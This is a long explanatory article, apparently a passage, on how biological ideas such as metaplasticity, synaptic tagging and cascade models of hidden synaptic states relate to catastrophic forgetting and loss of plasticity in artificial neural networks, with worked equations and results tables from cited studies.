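# Metaplasticity and active forgetting as models for learning in artificial neural networks

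## Synapses, weights and the two ways continual learning fails

Researchers have borrowed metaplasticity and active forgetting from animal memory to improve learning in artificial neural networks. In metaplasticity, earlier activity alters how readily, or in which direction, a connection between nerve cells will later change. Active forgetting is driven by dedicated biological processes rather than passive decay. Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely modelled on nerve tissue, that learn from examples, and most current artificial intelligence runs on them. These networks learn well when all their data are available at once, but do much worse at continual learning, which means learning from data whose content changes over time, without retraining from scratch. The usual workaround, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and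 colleagues, 2024), is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

### Synapses and how they change

Neurons, the nerve cells of the brain, pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. When an electrical impulse reaches the end of one neuron, it releases a chemical transmitter into a narrow gap, and the transmitter activates receptors on the next neuron. *Coupled feedback loops maintain synaptic long-term potentiation* explains that the strength of a synapse depends on how much transmitter an impulse releases and on the number and sensitivity of the receptors. Plasticity is the ability of a synapse or a whole network to change through learning.

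Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting strengthening of a synapse, and long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting weakening. Two 1973 papers described LTP in rabbits. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) quotes the researchers' uncertainty about whether an intact animal makes any use of the effect in real life.

Experimenters usually produce LTP by stimulating a nerve pathway at high frequency, or by making the sending and receiving neurons fire together repeatedly. When the firing is paired, an input that arrives just before the receiving neuron fires classically strengthens the synapse, and one that arrives just after weakens it. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, trace the most studied form of LTP to the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane of the receiving neuron. This channel opens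 only if transmitter binds to it while the neuron is already electrically excited, so it detects when the two events coincide. Calcium then flows in and starts the chemical reactions that change the synapse. It can start either LTP or LTD, depending on the size, timing and location of the calcium signal.

Some experiments tie these changes directly to memory. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, mice learned to fear a tone. A day later, the researchers used light to induce LTD at connections running from auditory regions to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. For up to 14 days afterward, the mice froze far less when they heard the tone, but their fear of the training context did not change. Inducing LTP with light later restored their fear of the tone.

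### Units, weights and training

In an artificial network, units correspond to neurons and weights correspond to synaptic strengths. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two units. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. Signals enter at the first layer, for instance as the brightness of each pixel in an image, pass through "hidden" layers, and leave the last layer as an answer.

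Training starts from small random weights. A loss function condenses the network's errors on the training data into a single number, $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A lower loss means fewer or smaller errors. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. For every weight it needs a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and it then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

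$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$, the gradient, is the list of slopes, and $\eta$, the learning rate, scales the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight falls by 0.02. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error.

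### Catastrophic forgetting

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. The split-MNIST test divides the ten digits into five pairs, which a network learns one after another, starting with zeros and ones, then twos and threes. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) presents results in which accuracy on the first pair climbs close to 100% after training on that pair, then drops close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, after training on the second. Accuracy on the later pairs follows much the same pattern. This sharp loss of earlier learned performance when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

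An obvious suspicion is that the network is too small to hold five pairs. Joint training, which means training on all tasks at once, rules that out. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared the two regimes in a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. Sequential training gave each pair 2,000 steps. Joint training used the same total of 10,000 steps, but every step drew on images of all ten digits. They also varied what the network had to do when tested:

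| Question at test | Accuracy after sequential training | Accuracy after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two digits is it? (pair named) | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Is it the first or second digit of its pair? (pair not named) | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The 19.89% is almost exactly a fifth, the score of a network that recognises the last two digits it was trained on and gets the other eight wrong. When the network is told which pair a digit belongs to, it retains much of what it learned, so how severe forgetting appears depends heavily on how the network is tested. The right-hand column barely changes. Some setting of this network's weights handles all ten digits, but sequential training doesn't find it.

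The loss function explains why. Call the loss on the first pair $L_1$ and the loss on the second $L_2$. Joint training lowers their sum. Once sequential training has moved on, it lowers $L_2$ alone, and nothing in $L_2$ registers damage to $L_1$. A small step down $L_2$ changes $L_1$ by roughly

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2$$

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the products. If the sum is negative, the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions and $L_1$ rises. At the exact minimum of $L_1$ its slopes are all zero, so the first steps do little harm, but the weights soon leave that minimum and the conflict begins. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) lists such conflicting gradients as a major cause of forgetting, along with drift in the output layer, where learning new classes distorts the boundaries between old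 ones.

McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that neural networks forgot drastically after even a little training on new data, and McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic" because people forget so much less (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). Hinton and colleagues had expected milder forgetting in 1986, guessing that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still describes the problem as a central challenge, and tracks it in language models by measuring their loss on the original training data after further training on computer code.

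"Catastrophic forgetting" has another meaning in work on Hopfield networks, an older model of memory that stores patterns in the connections among its units. A Hopfield network can hold about 138 random patterns for every 1,000 units. Past that limit, it can no longer recall any of them. Zenke and Laborieux warn that this collapse is often called catastrophic forgetting too, although in this case limited capacity really is the cause, and letting old patterns fade prevents it. From here on, the term refers only to the overwriting that split-MNIST illustrates.

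### Loss of plasticity

After long training, a network can become worse at learning new things, even if it keeps its old skills. This decline is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. Every task used a different pair, and the tasks did not get harder over time. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model with no hidden layers, and some did worse. Each score covers only the task the network has just learned, so forgetting older tasks does not affect it.

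Another of their experiments separates the two failures more cleanly. They used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and added the classes five at a time. They kept training the network on the old classes, so it had no occasion to forget them. After each addition, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind beyond 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Both networks had access to the same images by then, so the gap came from the state in which earlier training had left the experienced network's weights.

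Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish two forms of plasticity loss. A network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but do poorly on unseen examples. They suspect that standard tests exaggerate the loss by switching abruptly between tasks. When they blended each task gradually into the next, on four benchmarks, networks stayed plastic for much longer. Dohare and colleagues did see plasticity decline on a problem that changes slowly, one binary input at a time, but their network had only five hidden units. Abrupt change probably explains much of the loss in the usual benchmarks, but perhaps not all of it.

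### The stability-plasticity dilemma and three borrowed ideas

Freezing every weight in a network would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning, while letting every weight change freely allows new learning to overwrite old. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. It describes catastrophic forgetting well but loss of plasticity less well, since the networks of Dohare and colleagues lost their ability to learn even though ordinary backpropagation does nothing to protect old tasks. A remedy for one failure may therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

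Engineers have taken three ideas from neuroscience, and each suggests a different remedy. Metaplasticity suggests making weights harder to change once old tasks depend on them, as elastic weight consolidation does by penalising changes to those weights. Active forgetting suggests that a learner can benefit from clearing some of what it has stored. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reviews experiments in which the growth of new neurons in the adult brain made older memories less specific. The loss or replacement of little-used neurons suggests recycling idle units, as in continual backpropagation, which repeatedly gives a few of them new starting weights.

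### How to judge a comparison with the brain

A brain and a network can share a function (what a process achieves) without sharing a mechanism (how it works). Backpropagation is an example. To work out how much each connection contributed to an error, it multiplies the error by the same weights that carried the signal forward. This requires exactly matched wiring in both directions, which most neuroscientists think is impossible in a brain. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, multiplied the errors by random weights instead, and useful teaching signals still reached multiple layers, so a different mechanism did the same job. The brain must have some way of adjusting the right synapses after a mistake, but that alone doesn't tell us which mechanism it uses, and *Cellular and subcellular specialization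 enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes this as unknown.

Any algorithm said to be modeled on biology raises three questions: whether the biological claim is well supported, whether the algorithm keeps the feature responsible for the effect in the brain, and whether controlled experiments show that this feature causes the improvement in performance.

Research on long-term potentiation (LTP) offers a demanding standard for biological claims. A 2019 review by Abraham and colleagues set out four kinds of evidence that would tie memory to synaptic change. Learning should leave detectable changes at synapses. Making those changes in an untrained animal should create the memory. Preventing them should prevent learning, and undoing them later should erase what the animal learned. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that prevent the changes, and very little from attempts to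 create a memory artificially. Despite decades of research, Abraham and colleagues saw no conclusive proof that memories reside at synapses. Newer and less studied claims about the brain deserve at least as much caution.

An algorithm can be named after a biological mechanism without keeping the feature that makes the mechanism work. A weight is a single number, while a synapse contains a system of interacting molecules with its own history. Leaving out most of that chemistry does no harm if it is incidental, but matters a great deal if the stored history protects the memory.

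Cause is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because a method can beat plain backpropagation for reasons unrelated to its biological inspiration. Continual backpropagation, which recycles idle units, kept networks plastic through thousands of object-recognition tasks. L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, also kept them plastic without replacing any units, although it scored lower. To show that choosing idle units matters, an experimenter would need a closer control, such as a network that resets the same number of units at random.

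## How synapses regulate their own plasticity

A burst of stimulation can leave a synapse's strength unchanged but alter how the next burst changes it. *Metaplasticity* (Abraham and Bear, 1996) named this effect and described it as a higher-order form of synaptic plasticity. Experimenters can detect it only by trying to induce LTP or LTD and checking whether they get more or less than in an untreated synapse. Metaplasticity also makes some older results harder to interpret. If an animal's synapses show little LTP after learning, the learning may have strengthened them nearly to their maximum or made them harder to change.

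Metaplasticity covers two kinds of regulation that are easy to confuse. Homeostatic metaplasticity keeps a neuron's activity within a workable range by making its synapses harder to strengthen after high activity and easier to strengthen after low activity. Consolidating metaplasticity protects a change by making the altered synapse harder to alter again. The two can conflict because a neuron that has fired heavily while storing a memory can reduce its activity by weakening synapses, possibly including those that hold the memory. Engineers trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting mostly borrow the consolidating kind, but the best-known theory of metaplasticity is about the homeostatic kind.

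### A threshold that moves

That theory began as an answer to a mathematical problem. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to fire the receiving one. On its own, this rule is unstable. Lee (2023) explains in *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* that a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron respond more, so the two neurons fire together more often and the synapse strengthens again. Weakening likewise leads to more weakening, until the neuron stops firing.

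Cooper, Liberman and Oja tried to fix this in 1979 by adding a threshold. Active synapses strengthened when the receiving neuron responded above the threshold and weakened when it responded below. But the threshold was constant, so synapses grew without limit if it was too low and all shrank to nothing if it was too high.

In 1982 Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro let the threshold move with the neuron's recent activity, and their rule now carries their initials, BCM. Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017), in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule*, study a version that comes to this for each synapse $i$:

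$$\Delta w_i \propto x_i\,y\,(y-\theta), \qquad \theta \text{ tracks the recent average of } y^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of the synapse, $x_i$ is the activity arriving at it, and $y$ is the receiving neuron's response, the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its synapse's strength. The modification threshold $\theta$ determines whether active synapses strengthen or weaken. Suppose the neuron responds at $y = 4$. After a busy period, with $\theta = 6$, the factor $y(y-\theta)$ is $4 \times (4-6) = -8$, and the active synapses weaken. If inactivity then lowers $\theta$ to 2, the same response gives $4 \times (4-2) = +8$, and the same synapses strengthen. A synapse with no input ($x_i = 0$) does not change in either case.

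Squaring the response makes the rule stable. If a neuron always responds at 3, its threshold climbs towards 9, well above the response, and its synapses weaken. If it always responds at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and its synapses strengthen. The threshold matches the response only when the response is 1. In the 1982 version, the threshold depended on average activity raised to a power greater than one, which has a similar effect. According to Udeigwe and colleagues, the average of $y^2$ came later.

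The rule also makes neurons selective. If a neuron receives two patterns equally often and responds to both at 1, $\theta$ is also 1. This equilibrium is unstable. If the responses drift to 1.1 and 0.9, the threshold becomes $(1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01$. The larger response is now above the threshold and grows, while the smaller one is below it and shrinks. They stop changing at 2 and 0, where $\theta = (4 + 0)/2 = 2$ equals the larger response. The neuron now responds to only one pattern, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at one angle and ignore others.

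All of this depends on the threshold adjusting fast enough. When Udeigwe and colleagues simulated a neuron whose threshold took a quarter as long to adjust as its synapses did, it settled on one pattern and stayed there. With a threshold 1.7 times slower than the synapses, its responses oscillated, though it still favoured one pattern. When the threshold was 2.5 times slower, the neuron lost its selectivity. In another simulation, where one pattern was stronger than the other, the balance broke down even though the threshold was slightly faster than the synapses.

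Real neurons may have trouble meeting this speed limit. In *Models of Metaplasticity*, Yger and Gilson (2015) put the time constant at about ten minutes for changes like LTP and about a day for synaptic scaling, a homeostatic adjustment of all a neuron's synapses together. A threshold that moved as slowly as synaptic scaling would probably be too slow to stop LTP from running away. However, the two timescales may overlap more than these figures suggest, because some experiments have found metaplasticity that acts within hours.

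### Priming, darkness and learning

The rule requires active synapses to weaken whenever they fail to drive the receiving neuron hard enough, and in the 1980s many neuroscientists doubted that this happened. In 1992 Dudek and Bear showed that it did in slices of hippocampus, a region central to memory. Low-frequency stimulation produced LTD, high-frequency stimulation produced LTP, and an intermediate frequency produced no net change. Experimenters could now measure this crossover frequency in place of $\theta$ and test whether earlier activity moved it.

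In 1992, Huang and colleagues primed synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, meaning that they stimulated them before the main stimulus. They used either weak high-frequency bursts or single strong shocks, followed by a stimulus that normally induces LTP. According to *Metaplasticity in the human swallowing system*, the priming reduced or blocked the later LTP, probably because it had activated NMDA receptors, the channels that detect when two neurons are active together. Yger and Gilson note that the effect lasted more than an hour. They also review experiments in which priming made LTD easier to induce for at least two hours afterward, which a raised threshold predicts, as it does the reduced LTP.

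Not all priming fits the BCM rule, in which the neuron's own response sets its threshold. *Pathway-specific TNF-mediated metaplasticity in hippocampal area CA1* describes a form in which stimulating one group of synapses in the rodent hippocampus suppresses LTP and promotes LTD at a separate group, even if the receiving neurons never fire. This form does not need NMDA receptors and appears to involve astrocytes, support cells that release signalling molecules onto nearby synapses.

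Experiments on vision test the opposite prediction, that inactivity lowers the threshold. *Experience-dependent modification of synaptic plasticity in visual cortex* (Kirkwood, Rioult and Bear, 1996) compared slices of visual cortex from rats deprived of light with slices from rats raised normally. Across a range of stimulation frequencies, the deprived cortex showed more LTP and less LTD. As little as two days of light could reverse the difference. Because the rats' experience differed while the test stimuli were the same, this is more direct evidence for a sliding threshold than any model's fit to the development of vision.

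Part of the mechanism is known. NMDA receptors contain different versions of a component called GluN2. In quiet cortex the GluN2B version becomes more common, and receptors containing it stay open longer and let in more calcium, which favours LTP. Activity shifts the balance towards GluN2A, which rises within two hours when animals return to the light after a period in darkness. Genetically altering this ratio in mice also altered their LTP thresholds, so the ratio appears to cause the shift. Lee also describes a different mechanism, in which chemicals such as neuromodulators act on later stages of plasticity. They can switch synapses into a state that allows only LTP or only LTD, rather than changing the level of activity at which one gives way to the other.

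A sliding threshold could explain how a mouse's visual cortex changes when one eye is closed. Each side of the visual cortex normally responds mainly to the opposite eye. After that eye has been closed for three days, the cortex's response to it falls by about half. Over the next several days, the response to the open eye doubles, although what that eye sees has not changed. According to the BCM model, losing its main input lowers the cortex's average activity, which lowers the threshold for LTP until signals from the open eye that were once too weak to cause it become strong enough.

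Two controls suggest that synaptic scaling does not explain this recovery, although it too strengthens synapses after activity falls. The second eye's gain does not appear if researchers close both eyes, even after three days with only one closed, so it depends on what the open eye sees and not just on reduced cortical activity. Blocking NMDA receptors also prevents the gain, but synaptic scaling does not need those receptors. Lee finds the same pattern in adult mice that have lost their vision, where only some inputs to the visual cortex strengthen and blocking NMDA receptors stops the strengthening. Lee still allows that synaptic scaling may matter when activity changes drastically.

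Another visual experiment supports the BCM rule less clearly than it first seemed to. The rule predicts that a closed eye, which still sends random activity to the cortex, should lose its connections faster than a silent one. Experimenters silenced the retina with a toxin, and the silenced eye did keep more of its influence than a closed eye. But later recordings from awake animals found that the neurons relaying signals from the eye to the cortex were still firing together in bursts. This synchrony, rather than silence, may have protected the synapses.

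Learning can also change how much LTP a later stimulus produces. In *Functional Metaplasticity of Hippocampal Schaffer Collateral-CA1 Synapses Is Reversed in Chronically Epileptic Rats* (2017), Rehberg, Kirschstein and colleagues trained rats for seven days to find a platform hidden under water. A day later they took slices of hippocampus and applied a strong stimulus. In healthy adolescent rats, synapses rose to 188% of their starting strength in untrained animals but only 134% in trained ones. In healthy adults, training made almost no difference (133% untrained, 138% trained). In adult rats with epilepsy, training had the opposite effect to that in healthy adolescents, and LTP was higher in trained rats (152%) than in untrained ones (115%).

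Learning seems to have raised the threshold for LTP in the adolescent animals, but Rehberg and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Swimming is physical exertion and may be stressful, and stress reduces LTP in this part of the brain. Forming memories of the platform might also have already strengthened the synapses, leaving less room for further LTP. Testing with a single stimulus cannot distinguish this from a raised threshold. The deprivation experiments are stronger evidence of a change in threshold because LTP rose while LTD fell.

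### Tags and proteins

A memory that lasts more than a day needs changes that persist, but LTP often fades sooner. Its early phase lasts less than three hours and does not require the neuron to make new proteins. Its late phase lasts much longer and usually requires new proteins. This raises the question of why late LTP appears only at synapses that received the right stimulation, since a neuron makes most of its proteins in the cell body, and they could spread from there to any of its synapses.

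Frey and Morris (1997), in *Synaptic tagging and long term potentiation*, proposed a solution that neuroscientists now call synaptic tagging and capture:

1. Stimulation strengthens a synapse and leaves a temporary chemical mark there, the tag. Setting the tag requires no new protein.
2. Strong stimulation, at the same synapse or at others on the same neuron, makes the neuron produce proteins that can stabilise LTP.
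3. The proteins spread through the neuron, but only tagged synapses capture them.
4. A synapse that captures them keeps its new strength. If the tag fades before any proteins arrive, the synapse returns to its earlier strength.

Frey and Morris tested this with two separate inputs to the same group of neurons. Weak stimulation of one input normally produced only early LTP, but it produced late LTP if they had already stimulated the other input strongly. They then blocked protein production and stimulated one input strongly. This should not have produced late LTP on its own, but it did if the other input had received strong stimulation before the block, presumably because the neurons had already made the proteins. The tag lasted less than three hours.

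Chong, Ang and Sajikumar (2025), in *Beyond boundaries*, measured how long each part of the process lasts in hippocampal slices from male mice. Their weak stimulus was 21 pulses in about a fifth of a second. Their strong one was three trains of 100 pulses, ten minutes apart. They varied the order and the interval, then measured the weakly stimulated synapses hours later:

| Order of stimulation | Interval | Final strength of the weakly stimulated synapses (% of starting strength) |
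|---|---|---|
| Weak only | None | 105% |
| Strong, then weak | 30 minutes | 152% |
| Strong, then weak | 3 hours | 141% |
| Strong, then weak | 6 hours | 150% |
| Strong, then weak | 9 hours | 149% |
| Weak, then strong | 30 minutes | 135% |
| Weak, then strong | 3 hours | 96% |

This asymmetry is consistent with a short-lived tag and much longer-lasting proteins. Chong and colleagues also found signs of metaplasticity. They gave one input 14 pulses, which normally cause strengthening that disappears within half an hour. The pulses had no lasting effect when they came an hour before strong stimulation of the other input, but they left the synapses at 154% of their starting strength when they came after it. The strong stimulation may have lowered the threshold for LTP at neighbouring synapses, or it may have supplied proteins to a brief, weak tag. Eleven pulses had no lasting effect, regardless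 of what preceded them.

Studies of behaviour suggest that the window is shorter than nine hours, a length that would let an important event preserve trivial memories formed long afterwards. A strong experience can help an animal retain a weak lesson, but not if the experience comes two or three hours before the lesson. Chong and colleagues suggest that the window may close sooner in a living animal because the hippocampus receives chemical signals from the rest of the brain, which are absent in slices.

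The condition of the slices may also affect the split between early and late LTP, which the tagging scheme depends on. *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis* reports that a single train of stimulation produced LTP that stayed stable for more than eight hours in mouse slices, after the laboratory improved its dissection, oxygen supply and temperature control. LTP in the laboratory's earlier slices had faded within three hours. According to the paper's title, long-lasting LTP also develops without protein synthesis. Tagging could still happen in the brain, but a weak stimulus that fails to produce lasting LTP in one laboratory may produce it in another, so every tagging experiment needs its own control with weak stimulation alone.

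Capture explains how a change survives, but it does not by itself show that the synapse resists later changes, as consolidating metaplasticity requires. Evidence for resistance comes from attempts to reverse LTP. By 1980 researchers had found that stimulating hippocampal synapses once a second could erase LTP, but only within minutes of its induction. Chong and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which lasting LTP at one input protected another input against a stimulus that would have reset it. These results show that a strengthened synapse can become harder to weaken, at least for a while and under artificial stimulation.

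### Spines that last and spines that don't

Researchers can follow consolidation in living animals over weeks or months by tracking dendritic spines, the small bumps on a receiving neuron where most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit. Microscopes can image single spines in a live mouse, so researchers can return to the same stretch of neuron and see which spines have appeared, grown or disappeared.

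In 2009, Yang, Pan and Gan tracked dendritic spines in the cortex of mice that were learning a motor skill or having new sensory experiences. Both led to new spines and the loss of old ones, and the animals with more remodelling improved more. Most new spines soon disappeared, but a small fraction persisted, along with most of the spines that had formed early in life and survived later pruning. They proposed that these stable spines help to hold lifelong memories. The result is a correlation, so it does not show that a mouse would lose the skill without those spines.

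Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2015. They designed a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. After mice had learned a motor task, shining the light on their motor cortex disrupted the skill. The same treatment in the same region left the skill intact when the labelled spines came from learning a different task. The result shows that the skill depended on a group of strengthened synapses. It also meets a demanding part of the standard that Abraham and colleagues set for tying memory to synapses, because undoing the changes disrupted what the animal had learned. The experiment did not test whether anything had protected those synapses from later learning.

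In the hippocampus, by contrast, spines may all be temporary. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer reported in 2015 that spines in one part of the mouse hippocampus lasted only one to two weeks on average. Their data fitted a single population of spines, with no sign of a permanent group. If spines disappear at a constant rate, about 5% survive for three average lifetimes, so nearly all the connections would turn over within about six weeks. Memories that depend on the hippocampus last roughly three to four weeks in mice, and Attardo and colleagues suggested that these memories are temporary because the synapses don't last.

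Stable spines therefore cannot be the brain's general method of keeping memories. The hippocampus may hold some memories only until other regions take over, or new spines may restore an old pattern as the original spines disappear. An algorithm that protects individual weights indefinitely resembles the neocortex more than the hippocampus, but even in the neocortex most spines that form during learning do not last.

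### How much protection, and for what?

Homeostatic metaplasticity is the better established of the two kinds. Researchers have shifted the balance between LTP and LTD in one direction with priming and in the other with darkness, found the shift in many brain regions, and worked out part of the chemistry behind it. The idea of one threshold for the whole neuron has less support. According to Zenke and Laborieux, researchers looking for such a threshold had some success, but they also found many forms of metaplasticity at individual synapses. In hippocampal slices, for example, the balance of GluN2A and GluN2B can change at one synapse depending on that synapse's recent activity. A neuron-wide threshold and local ones may well coexist.

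There is good evidence that consolidation makes some synaptic changes lasting, and some evidence that it makes them resistant to reversal. Engineers are most interested in a stronger claim, that a synapse becomes more resistant the more an old memory depends on it. None of the experiments above tested this. Tagging and capture stabilises a change because something else happened to the same neuron within a few hours. That may be a useful sign that an event was worth remembering, but it does not measure how badly the animal would perform if the synapse changed.

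To test this directly, researchers would have to estimate how much each of many synapses contributes to an old memory, teach the animal something new that uses the same neurons, and then check whether the synapses that contributed most had changed least. The light-sensitive protein of Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues shows what a group of spines contributes together, but not which spines contribute most. Spine size is not a reliable measure of importance either, since a small synapse may be essential and a large one may matter little if others can replace it. Theorists have also asked how synapses could protect old memories in this way without measuring importance. In one proposal, the cascade model, a synapse passes through hidden states in which it becomes progressively harder to change.

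## Why a synapse with hidden states can keep memories longer

Each new memory changes some of the synapses that hold older ones. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, calculated that this overwriting destroys a memory within about a minute when a synapse can only be weak or strong, even with a billion synapses. Memories last much longer if each synapse also has hidden states, which affect how easily its strength changes but not the strength itself.

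### The ideal observer

Theorists study storage separately from retrieval by imagining an ideal observer who can read the strength of every synapse directly. A real brain has to retrieve memories through the activity of its neurons, so the memory lifetime calculated for an ideal observer is an upper limit.

Suppose memories arrive at a constant rate $r$ in a population of $N$ synapses. Each memory is a random pattern that requires about half of the synapses to be strong and the rest to be weak. A synapse not already at the required strength flips to it with probability $q$.

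Now follow one memory. Its signal is the number of synapses that match its pattern, beyond the number expected by chance. Just after storage, the signal is roughly $qN$. Later memories disturb each synapse with probability $q$, so the signal shrinks by a factor of $e^{-qrt}$ after a time $t$. The other memories also create accidental matches and mismatches. Like the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses, these vary by about $\sqrt{N}$, and this variation is the noise. Leaving out constant factors,

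$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{qN\,e^{-qrt}}{\sqrt{N}} = q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qrt}$$

The observer can detect the memory until this ratio falls to 1, which happens at

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{qr}$$

Memory lifetime grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses, so adding more synapses extends it little. With $q = 0.1$, $r = 1$ and $10^8$ synapses, the starting ratio is 1,000 and a memory survives about 69 later ones. With $10^{10}$ synapses, a hundred times as many, it survives about 92, only 23 more.

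Making synapses harder to flip helps more, but it weakens new memories, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. With $10^8$ synapses, lowering $q$ to 0.01 raises the lifetime to about 460 memories and cuts the starting ratio tenfold, to 100. Setting $q = e/\sqrt{N}$ gives the longest possible lifetime, about 3,700 memories, but the starting ratio is then only 2.7, however many synapses there are. Fusi and colleagues object that fresh memories are vivid, whereas these would be barely detectable from the start.

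Even when synapses have more than two strengths, memory lifetime grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses, $N$. With $m$ strengths, lifetimes can grow by a factor of $m^2$, but only if strengthening and weakening are accurately balanced. Some older models had lifetimes proportional to $N$ because their synapses could strengthen or weaken without limit, which no physical synapse can do.

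### A cascade of hidden states

In the cascade model, a synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has its own series of hidden states. An event that pushes against the synapse's current strength may flip it. An event in the same direction as its current strength cannot strengthen or weaken it further, but may move it one state deeper, where it is harder to flip. With five states for each strength, the probabilities are:

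| Hidden state | Chance that an opposing event flips the synapse | Chance that a matching event moves it deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/8 | None (deepest state) |

A strengthening event makes a weak synapse in state 1 strong. If the synapse receives a weakening event instead, it stays equally weak but moves to state 2, where the next strengthening event has only a 50% chance of flipping it. Another weakening event may move it to state 3, and so on. Whenever the synapse flips, it enters state 1 of the other strength, so it becomes easy to change again. Without this reset, synapses would keep moving into states that are harder to change until almost none could learn. State 5 has the same chance of flipping as state 4 because this keeps the number of synapses in each of the five states equal when strengthening and weakening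 events are equally common.

At any moment, then, some synapses are easy to change and others are hard to change. The first group gives a new memory a strong signal, and the second preserves part of that signal after the first has been overwritten. Adding up many exponential decays with very different speeds produces something close to a power law, in which the signal falls as $t^{-k}$. The signal is then roughly $N t^{-k}$, and it meets the noise when

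$$N t^{-k} = \sqrt{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = N^{1/(2k)}$$

With power-law forgetting, a memory's lifetime grows as a power of the number of synapses, $N$, rather than logarithmically. In simulations by Fusi and colleagues, $k$ was about 3/4, which makes the lifetime grow as $N^{2/3}$. They estimated that chance firing alone could trigger a possible change at a synapse every five seconds. At that rate, a memory held by a million two-state synapses that always flip would last about 30 seconds, compared with about 14 hours under power-law forgetting. For a billion synapses, power-law forgetting would extend the lifetime from about a minute to almost 60 days.

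More hidden states extend the power-law decay but weaken the starting signal, which is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ states. With 100,000 synapses, ten states per strength work best. For that case, the formula that Fusi and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives a starting signal-to-noise ratio of about 76 and a lifetime of about 320 memories. The cascade does better on both measures than two-state synapses with $q = 0.1$, which would start at a ratio of 32 and last about 35 memories.

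The exact probabilities don't matter much. Fusi and colleagues also started from random probabilities and used a computer to search for better ones. They found many different solutions with similar performance, and the best gained about 30% over a limited range of population sizes.

It is less clear how much the movement between states contributes. A mixed population, in which each synapse has its own fixed chance of flipping, can also forget by a power law. In direct comparisons the cascade kept a stronger signal, partly because a synapse that receives repeated strengthening becomes harder to weaken. But *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) points out that the cascade's performance does not grow faster with $N$ than that of a mixed population. That review describes the cascade's lifetime as growing like $\sqrt{N}$, somewhat slower than the 2005 simulations suggested.

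### Connected beakers

Forgetting more slowly than the cascade does would extend memory lifetimes further, but only up to a limit. Suppose a synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each of size 1 when new and fading as $t^{-k}$. If the changes are random, the variance of the strength is the sum of $t^{-2k}$ over all past memories, which stays finite only if $k > 1/2$. At $k = 1/2$, the variance grows only logarithmically, which a synapse with a limited range can just about accommodate. The slowest practical power law is therefore about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the formula above then gives a lifetime proportional to $N$.

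Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, built a synapse that forgets at this rate. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and the levels in the others are hidden. Strengthening pours liquid into the first beaker, and weakening removes some. Liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels even out:

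$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_{k,k+1}\,(u_{k+1}-u_k)$$

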